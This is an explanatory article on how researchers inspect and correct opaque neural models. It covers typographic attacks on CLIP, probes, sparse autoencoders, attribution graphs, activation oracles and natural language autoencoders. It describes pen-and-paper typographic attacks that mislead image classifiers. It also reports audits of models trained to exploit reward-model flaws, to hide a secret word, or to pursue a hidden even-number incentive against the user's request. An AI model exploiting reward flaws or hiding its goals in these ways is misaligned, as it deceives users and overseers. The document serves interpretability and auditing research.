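# How people inspect and correct large neural models whose internal representations are hard to read

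## What is opaque in a neural model, and where can a person step in?

A neural model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large models have millions or billions of these numbers. Engineers choose the architecture, training procedure and data, but nobody decides what each number will stand for, so the values in a finished model have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the values mean. Some also use their findings to correct the model, and others build maps, sliders and dashboards in the hope that people who do not develop models professionally can do the same.

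One fault in image classifiers is simple enough to trace from start to finish. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, matches pictures with pieces of text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a written word in a picture can determine how CLIP classifies it, despite the object next to the word. The technology news site The Decoder described the best-known case, in which CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI pointed out at the time that the attack needs only pen and paper. One study asked experts to find and repair this fault.

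*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a written word in a photograph misleads models that recognise images. It used 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word on a sticky note, and a copy of each photograph with the word covered. Across 99 image-text models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower when the word was visible. One of OpenAI's CLIP models, ViT-L-14, fell from 99% to 40%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, chat models that accept images and have since been replaced by newer ones, lost only about 3 and 8 points. So the fault matters most in products that rely on a smaller image model for recognition. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses stickers to test for it in household robots, and *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that added text lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma classifier from 84% to 62% on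 one test set.

### From a photograph to a label

In its common form, CLIP's image half cuts a photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions in the picture, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. The *weights* are the numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every photograph. The *activations* are the numbers a layer computes for a particular input. A *representation* is the way those activations encode information about the input.

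Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a standard layer as an addition to a running total. If h is the activation that enters the layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

new h = h + A(h) + M(h + A(h)),

where A is the output of the attention heads and M that of the MLP. Since everything is a sum, a researcher can ask what a single head contributed and take that contribution out.

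One extra position, which corresponds to no patch, summarizes the whole picture and supplies the picture's *embedding*, a vector that represents an item and lies close to the vectors of similar items. CLIP's text half produces embeddings for candidate labels such as "clock" and "taxi". To classify the picture, the program computes the cosine of the angle between the picture's embedding u and each label's embedding v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and outputs the label with the highest cosine. When a note reading "taxi" is beside the clock, the picture's embedding is closer to "taxi" than to "clock". An *embedding-based system* is any system that classifies, searches, recommends or generates by comparing or moving embeddings.

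### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is one number in the list. The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that make this number large. OpenAI did this for one version of CLIP and found a neuron that responds to spiders, the word "spider" and Spider-Man, and another that responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". Because of the second neuron, putting dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank. Many other neurons respond to inputs that have no clear connection, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

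Conversely, a property may have no neuron of its own. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected the information lay along a *direction* (a vector in activation or embedding space along which one property increases) or in some more complicated shape.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, offers the leading explanation, which is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats this as a pigeonhole argument, since there are too few neurons for each property to have its own.

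*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three properties and two neurons. Three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart in a plane, represent the properties, so any two arrows have an inner product of −½. If a photograph has only property A, at strength t, the readings along the three arrows are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If A and B are both present at strength t, the same rule gives t/2 for each, half the true value. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading can distinguish that photograph from one with none of the properties.

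Inspecting the neurons one at a time is more confusing. If arrow A runs along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's value is t for A and −t/2 for either B or C, so its value alone does not distinguish B from C. Rearranging the arrows would not help much. For d arrows of length one in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, and the 120-degree arrangement already reaches that minimum. The packing works in practice because most properties are absent from most inputs, so collisions are rare.

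A neuron can respond to unrelated things without any packing, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of storing two properties along perpendicular directions, then rotating both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both properties, but the directions still don't overlap, and rotating them back gives a clean reading. In this case, an inspector only needs to find better axes. Real overlap is worse because a change along one direction also disturbs the directions that overlap with it. This is one source of *side effects*, or unintended changes in behaviour.

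For these reasons, much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying directions, which tools such as sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Even a complete list of directions might not be readable because, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may use concepts that people have no word for.

### Observe, form a hypothesis, intervene, check

Methods for correcting a model through its internals follow the same loop, in which a person observes the model, forms a hypothesis about where a behaviour comes from, intervenes there, and checks what changed. Hufe and colleagues completed this loop for the pasted word.

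They began with *probes*, small classifiers that each predict one property from a model's activations. At every layer, they trained one probe to identify the object and another to identify the pasted word. The object probe's accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the model and passed 99% at the end. These gains came from the attention heads.

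A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. The researchers hypothesized that a few attention heads carry a word written in a picture to the summary position. To find these heads, they added words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell on that area. In the smallest model, most heads showed no preference for the area, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

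The researchers set the suspected heads' contributions to the summary position to zero, one head after another. They kept a head silenced if that improved accuracy on pictures with a word pasted on them, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. They silenced 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in ViT-L. In a separate test, they gradually turned the heads' attention away from the picture and the pasted word lost its influence, which is good evidence that these heads cause the fault.

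With the correction, ViT-L's accuracy on 1,000 photographs with handwritten notes rose from 54% to 71%, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Across models, however, accuracy at recognising printed words fell by between 8 and 30 points. That loss is acceptable in a melanoma classifier but not in a system that sorts scanned letters. The correction may also fail in some chat models, which take information from the patch positions as well as from the summary, so the word can still affect their output. Barez and colleagues make the general point that finding a mechanism, and even confirming that it is causal, does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

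Different people can help at different points in this loop. Developers can change the weights and the training data. Auditors, who look for failures in models that others built, bring test cases and skepticism. Subject-matter specialists know which cues a model should rely on. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) recall a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag common in horse photographs. Its answers were correct, so its accuracy score did not reveal the problem. Hufe and colleagues found that a medical X-ray model encodes text more strongly than the skin-lesion model does, and they suspect the cause is the letter "R" that often appears on X-ray images. A radiologist knows that this letter marks the patient's right side, but an engineer may not.

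People without technical training can run the pen-and-paper test as well as anyone. They also know things an auditor can't look up, such as what they meant by a request or whether a chatbot has guessed their age correctly. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report that these users mostly want to know how confident a model is and what it is relying on, and care less about how it works inside.

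### Where a correction can go

The **input** is the easiest place to step in, because changing it requires no access to the model. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector over each picture and blurred any text it found. On pictures with digitally added words, this beat their own method, silencing heads inside the model, at every model size. For ViT-L, accuracy was 75% with blurring, 72% with silenced heads and 52% with neither. Blurring takes extra computation on every picture and doesn't help anyone understand the fault, but a correction inside the model should still have to beat a fix this simple.

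Silencing heads changes a model's **activations**. It is a form of *activation steering*, which means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output, without changing the weights. Changes to the **weights** last, and they include *weight edits*, which target particular parameters, and fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Earlier researchers also used fine-tuning to counter the effect of pasted words.

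A person can also step in before training by changing the **training data**. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that about 40% of their 1.1 billion training pairs had text in the picture. They dropped those pairs and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on pictures with a misleading word rose from 36% to 69%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose by two points. They warn that the resulting model may lose the ability to read text, a drawback similar to that of Hufe and colleagues' method. Only organisations that can afford the training run can use this approach, and in this case the run took 256 specialised chips.

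The last place a person can step in is the **picture on the screen**. Many tools show embeddings as a *map*, a two-dimensional picture computed from much longer vectors by a dimensionality-reduction method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Suppose an analyst maps a set of photographs and sees that the apples with "iPod" notes appear among the iPods. She drags them over to the other apples, and the software redraws the map to fit. This is *view steering*, which rearranges the map a person sees. CLIP compares the full embeddings and never uses the screen coordinates, so it will still classify the next apple with an "iPod" note as an iPod.

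*Model steering* changes what the model outputs. TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard that Huang and colleagues discuss, displays the model's internal representation of the user's demographic attributes and lets the user alter it. The chatbot then computes its reply from the altered activations. Whether an action counts as model steering depends on what the software does with it. Moving a slider may only recolour a chart, while dragging points would count if the software retrained the classifier on their new positions. A person can check by running the same inputs before and after the action and comparing the outputs.

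Huang and colleagues' November 2026 paper also sets out a four-dimensional design space for tools that work on a model's internals. *Interaction* is what the person does, which may be to inspect (read without altering), steer (shift behaviour, usually by degrees) or edit (make a precise change or removal). *Target* is the part of the model involved, such as activations, components like attention heads, circuits (small subnetworks that produce one behaviour) or parameters. *Referent* is what that part represents, whether a concept, a computation, information about the user or a behaviour. *Purpose* may be understanding the mechanism, learning about the world from it, decision support, auditing or control. TalkTuner, for instance, lets people inspect and steer activations that represent information about the user, for auditing and control. The scheme classifies tools by what they offer, not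 by whether people succeed with them. Of the eleven existing interfaces the paper classifies, four allow only inspection and none works on parameters. Three are for lay users, and of these only TalkTuner lets them change anything.

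## How can a person read what a model represents?

Reading a model means turning its activations into something a person can understand, without altering them. The methods differ mainly in where the terms used to describe the activations come from. With a probe or a trait vector, a person names a property first and then looks for it. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being given properties in advance, and people name them afterwards. A verbaliser is a language model that describes activations in ordinary English. All of these methods need access to the activations, so the person must work with the developer or choose a model whose weights are public.

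### Looking for a property chosen in advance

Probes, like the ones Hufe and colleagues trained to find pasted words, are the simplest of these tools. A researcher collects activations a from examples with and without a property, then fits weights w and a constant c so that w·a + c is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. This takes labelled examples and little computation.

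A probe's accuracy means little until researchers test it on new examples. An activation has thousands of numbers, so with only a few dozen examples, some direction will separate the two groups even if someone assigned the labels at random. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, trained a probe to detect sycophancy, which here meant that a model had changed its answer to suit the user. The probe's AUC was 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, but they measured it on the training examples and warn that it is probably too high.

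Researchers compute a *trait vector* by subtraction instead of fitting. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built vectors for empathy, toxicity, sycophancy and three other traits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to drive a dashboard for chatbot users. For each trait, they used five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot), with one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. Combining these ten prompts with 40 questions gave 400 replies per trait, and a second model discarded replies that did not show the requested behavior. The researchers averaged the activations within each reply, then averaged over each group of replies, and subtracted the opposite group's average from the trait group's to get the vector v.

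To score a new activation a, they compute

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖².

If a = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), then a·v = 6 and ‖v‖² = 4, so s = 6/4 = 1.5. The activation reaches 1.5 times as far as v in v's direction. The second number in a doesn't affect the score because v's second number is 0. Since v runs from one group's average to the other's, those two averages always score exactly 1 apart. But a score of zero has no fixed meaning, and a raw score of 0.5 for empathy may reflect a stronger tendency than the same score for toxicity. To put the traits on a common scale, the researchers wrote prompts meant to push each trait as high and as low as possible, simulated conversations with the messages in random order, and used the most extreme scores as the ends of the scale.

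The researchers also checked the scores by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write ten system prompts for each trait at every level from 1 to 10, then comparing the requested level with the score. A straight line explained at least 90% of the variation for all six traits. Three people, one of them an author, rated a sample of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average.

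This is good evidence that the scores follow what a prompt asks for. It is weaker evidence about how the chatbot then behaves, which the comparison did not measure. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best fit on these same prompts. In another check, under an ordinary assistant prompt, user messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the model sycophantic or the score barely registers sycophancy, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

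A high reading may also come from something that merely accompanies the property. If the sycophantic replies were longer or warmer than the honest ones, the vector partly measures length or warmth. Probes and trait vectors can also find only properties that someone thought to look for.

### Finding properties nobody named

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network, which researchers train on activations from a large collection of inputs to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

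x = Σ a_j v_j + b + ε.

Here x is the activation, v_j is the direction of *feature* j, a_j is the strength of that feature for this input, b is a constant offset, and ε is the error, or whatever the sum leaves out. Training rewards a small error and discourages using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards readable directions, so people have to supply the meaning afterwards.

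People usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For CLIP, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, average the embeddings of a feature's top images and compare this average with the embeddings of candidate labels, using the same cosine similarity that CLIP uses to classify. For a language model, a person or another model reads the top excerpts and writes a label, then tests whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test and still be wrong, because it may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "sticky notes" might respond to yellow squares, and the error would go unnoticed until the model was shown pink notes.

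A feature can also have a perfectly good label and no bearing on the answer in question. To find the features that matter for one answer, researchers compute an *attribution score*,

R_j = a_j × ∂y/∂a_j,

where y is the model's score for that answer. The derivative is the amount y changes per unit when someone nudges the feature's strength. In one example from Labarta and colleagues, CLIP classifies a person as a nurse rather than a doctor. A feature labelled "woman" has strength 3.3 and attribution 7.1, so the slope is about 2.2.

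The attribution score estimates how much y would fall if the feature were absent, and it is exact only when y depends on the feature in a straight line. Suppose y = a², where a is the feature's strength, and a = 3. The slope is 6, so the attribution is 6 × 3 = 18, but setting a to zero lowers y by only 9. The score can also be too low. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce the answer, so that y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), and both strengths are 1. A small change to either strength leaves y the same, so both features get an attribution of zero, although removing both would lower y from 1 to 0. For this reason, Labarta and colleagues treat a high attribution as a hypothesis. When the word "regular" on a picture misled a melanoma classifier, the feature with the highest attribution was one that responds to text. They confirmed its role by suppressing it, which restored the correct class.

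The choice of dictionary size also affects which features appear. A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs, while a larger one may have separate features for poodles and terriers, because a precise direction reproduces an activation better than a general one and still counts as a single feature. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. The general feature may remain but stop responding to breeds that have their own features, so that a feature labelled "dog" misses most poodles. Someone who wants to check everything a model does with dogs has to find all the related features, and no dictionary size gives the one correct list.

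An SAE's error term is easy to underestimate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The standard version left only 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of the variance in content. A few very large activations dominate the total, so an SAE that reproduces them scores well even if it misses much of the content. In one badly tuned run, almost no features were ever active, yet the SAE still explained 95% of the total variance while capturing none of the content. Doubling the dictionary reduced the unexplained share of content only slightly, to 13%. Whatever remains in the error has no feature, label or attribution score, and a person browsing the feature list sees no sign that it is missing.

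SAE features may not be the most readable units. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons most responsible for a given concept, such as "cat". These neurons matched the way people organise concepts more closely than SAE features did. So well-chosen neurons may still be readable, even though neurons can respond to more than one concept.

### Tracing an answer through the layers

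An attribution score links a feature only to the final answer. An *attribution graph* adds the steps in between by also scoring how much each feature contributes to features in later layers. To build one, researchers first train a *transcoder*, which uses a sparse set of features to predict a component's output from its input. An SAE, by contrast, reconstructs the activations at a single point in the model. The researchers then run the prompt through the model with the transcoder in place of the component, compute the scores between active features, and keep the strongest links.

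Šekrst and Geld recount the best-known example, by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin", and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active as an intermediate step. The link from Dallas through Texas to Austin was still only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and putting a California one in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the intermediate step, this swap would probably have failed.

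The graph describes the transcoder, which may compute the right outputs in a different way from the original model. The swap helps check for this because the researchers measure its effect in the original model. The check is only partly independent of the transcoder, since the swapped features still come from it. A graph also covers only one prompt and takes a lot of expert time to interpret, and the transcoder has to be trained first.

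### Putting activations into words

Verbalisers are meant to give similar insight with much less effort from the reader. Patchscopes takes the least work to set up, since it needs no training when a model is used to interpret its own activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A researcher runs the model on an input and copies the activation of one token (a word or piece of a word). They then paste it into a second run, on an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", and take the model's continuation as the reading. The result depends heavily on the sentence's wording and on which layers the researcher copies from and pastes into. Tests of Patchscopes usually try pasting into every layer and count a success if any output contains the answer, but someone who doesn't already know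 the answer can't tell which output is right. When Li and colleagues fixed both layers, accuracy at naming a country's currency fell from 31% to 9%.

LatentQA trains a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations. The training data pairs activations with questions and answers about the conversation they came from. For example, if the system prompt told a chatbot to adopt a formal tone, the second model must work out the tone from the chatbot's activations.

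*Activation Oracles* extend this recipe. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of exercise, yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words just before or after a passage, for about a million examples in total. The oracle receives a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, an early layer adds the activation v under inspection to the oracle's own activation h:

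h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Rescaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt. Training an oracle with 8 billion parameters took 10 GPU-hours, and anyone can then ask it questions in plain English.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation in text without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build NLAs from two copies of the model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor produces an estimate of h, AR(z), from the text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the two, ‖h − AR(z)‖². Because untrained copies produce nonsense, the researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude.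 Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that help the reconstructor, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

However, they take a lot of compute to train and run. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each activation then gets a description of about 500 tokens, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

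### How well verbalisers read

The first difficulty in testing a verbaliser is that it is a capable language model. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 the original text and the question, with no activations. This copy answered 64% of factual questions correctly, the same as a verbaliser trained on LatentQA and well above Patchscopes at 38%. They also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as LatentQA on most tasks. A verbaliser could therefore do well on such questions by recovering the text, which the person already has, and using its own stored knowledge. In another experiment, the verbaliser had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from that knowledge.

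Better tests use information that doesn't appear in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. So it extracts some real information from the activations, but it is usually wrong, and its answers don't indicate which ones are guesses.

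Jakkli and colleagues tried the released oracles on other tasks and were less impressed, judging 49% of the answers too vague to be useful. In their sharpest test, a model worked on maths problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 fragments of reasoning that fit both versions and gave the oracle the activations from each version, so the words were identical and only the model's state differed. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never detected the missing fact. It did better when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, detecting the change before it was visible in the text.

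Some of the poor results came from how people scored the oracles. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on Qwen, a family of open Chinese models, tend to answer "No" to everything. This gave 50% accuracy on one sycophancy test, even though the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well (AUC 0.83). They also retrained the oracle with better questions and activations from several layers, which made its answers less vague and less often fabricated. But when they trained it further on specific tasks, it never beat a simple linear probe. A probe is probably the better choice for a fixed question with labelled examples, and an oracle for open questions, such as why a model is about to change its answer.

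An oracle can also miss a concept that is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that confidently fail to name a concept even though a linear decoder can still recover it from inside the oracle.

The strongest positive results for NLAs come from audits. In one, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the model that scored its replies, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor various tools. With an NLA, the auditor could find the motive behind the odd behaviours without seeing any training data. An SAE trained on the same generic data as the NLA had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviours. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale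 when they asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's era or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text.

### Catching invented descriptions

These descriptions are useful, but they also contain many claims that the source text does not support. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Even so, a separate model given only the descriptions answered questions about properties of the text, such as topic and sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy. One text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that the passage concerns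 a real name, but offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Training does not remove these inventions, because it rewards recovering the activation whether or not the text is true. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports supporting evidence from Zhang and Turner, who trained one NLA from an ordinary starting point and another from deliberately implausible descriptions. The two NLAs recovered almost the same share of the variance, 70% and 68%. In the ordinary one, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

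The evidence is less clear on whether inventions become more common with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in their Claude models, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in all three open models they trained.

Lek and colleagues also show that a true and informative statement can receive no reward. If every activation has length one, and μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. For example, if there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right, the description "horizontal" rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the error stays at 2. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards text that helps to remove the noise.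 If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to choose "right". This method kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach, using a second model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Applying this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout made them vague and full of hedges. All their measures improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but some later declined even as reconstruction kept improving.

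For a person with a finished verbaliser, there are several practical checks:

- **Compare the description with the input.** This catches invented names and quotations at once.
- **Trust themes over details.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA might wrongly name a particular Korean chronicle when the text was indeed about Korean historical records.
- **Look for repetition.** True claims recur more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
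- **Delete a claim and reconstruct the activation again.** Removing true claims does more damage on average, but the effect is too noisy to judge one claim.
- **Ask several times.** On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only those on which at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 47% to 94%, though only 19% of the items survived.

Agreement between repeated answers filters out random guesses but not a consistent bias. The oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested kept answering arithmetic problems with "10" and "12", whatever the true answer was, so a person who relied on repetition would have believed wrong answers.

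Most of these checks also rely on a known answer, such as the input text or a known secret. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested has no such answer to check against, so it needs a different kind of evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this: an "ends in 91" feature, active since the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool.

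### Readable is not the same as used

A property can be readable without affecting the output. Take the earlier activation a = (3, 1), with trait vector v = (2, 0) and score 1.5. If the later layers compute y = 5a₂, they ignore the first number, so changing the trait would not change y, even though the score is correct and a probe could read the trait without error. This is why Hufe and colleagues silenced attention heads after their probes had found the pasted word.

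*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading tools help with this question. The researchers collected odd behaviours that arose naturally in language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30, so the names had caused the mistake. They then gave AI predictors the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an SAE, an Activation Oracle or an NLA.

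None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result held when the researchers replaced the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, with models from OpenAI and Google. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers did not let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The finding therefore applies only to reading without intervening, and it covers only naturally occurring behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models with deliberately implanted secrets.

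Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and tested whether an NLA could reveal when the mark had caused the error. Neither their improvements to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped. One explanation they suggest is that an activation carries little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, in which case even a well-trained verbaliser could not supply it.

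A person can also change something inside the model and watch the output. With an NLA, they can do this by editing its description of an activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the model had a hidden incentive to give even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often.

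The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but not that it must be a belief. It might equally represent the prompt's instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and the same edit would push the output the same way in all three cases.

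## Does inspection get harder as models grow?

Many interpretability researchers assume that inspection gets harder as models grow. This assumption combines three claims: a larger model has more to inspect, each part is harder to understand, and the amount of human attention available stays the same. Arithmetic largely supports the claims about quantity and attention. The evidence on whether each part gets harder to understand is mixed, and in several experiments a model's design or training seems to have mattered more than its size.

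### How much there is to read

The usual example is Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from its middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features (33,554,432). At one minute per feature, one person would need about 567,000 hours to read all 34 million, or some 280 years at 2,000 hours a year.

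This figure is too high in one way, because about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 11.7 million or so would take about 98 years. But the dictionary covers only one layer, and Templeton and colleagues think it is probably orders of magnitude short of everything the model represents. With their method, finding all the features in all the layers would take more computing power than training the model did.

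One minute per feature is a realistic guess. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three experts judging features with a visual tool, and their averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 minutes per judgment. One of the researchers later spent about eight hours reviewing 233 of the features more carefully with a language model's help, or two minutes each. At that pace, Claude 3 Sonnet's live features alone would take almost 200 years.

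These numbers depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose, so they don't measure how much a model holds. In the same model, researchers found about 1 million live features with the smallest dictionary, 2.7 million with the middle one and 11.7 million with the largest. There were clearly more features to find, but nobody knows how many there are in total or how that total depends on the size of the model.

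As models grow, the number of possible links between their attention heads increases much faster than the number of heads. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has 144 heads in 12 layers. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 5,120 heads in 80 layers, about 36 times as many. Because a head can pass information only to later layers, Pythia-160M has 9,504 possible links between heads, while Chinchilla has about 12.9 million, roughly 1,360 times as many. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists this growth in possible combinations among the main obstacles to inspecting models with 70 billion parameters or more.

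Most inspections don't require reading everything, though. On average, fewer than 300 of Claude 3 Sonnet's features were active on a given token. A person could read those in five hours, and attribution scores would shorten the list further. The 280-year estimate applies to someone checking the whole dictionary for problems nobody has thought to look for.

### Whether each part is harder to understand

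In theory, larger models could be either harder or easier to inspect. *Not All Attention Is Equal* presents the hypothesis that larger models pack more properties into shared neurons, which would make each property harder to isolate. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, started from the opposite possibility, that a larger network has more neurons available and so needs to share them less.

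Researchers compared nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers tested about 84 units per model and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

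When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newest designs were slightly harder. But this was the easiest possible version of the task, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply. So people could recognise the most extreme images without understanding how the unit usually behaves.

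This kind of testing is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing 34 million features would cost about $120 million.

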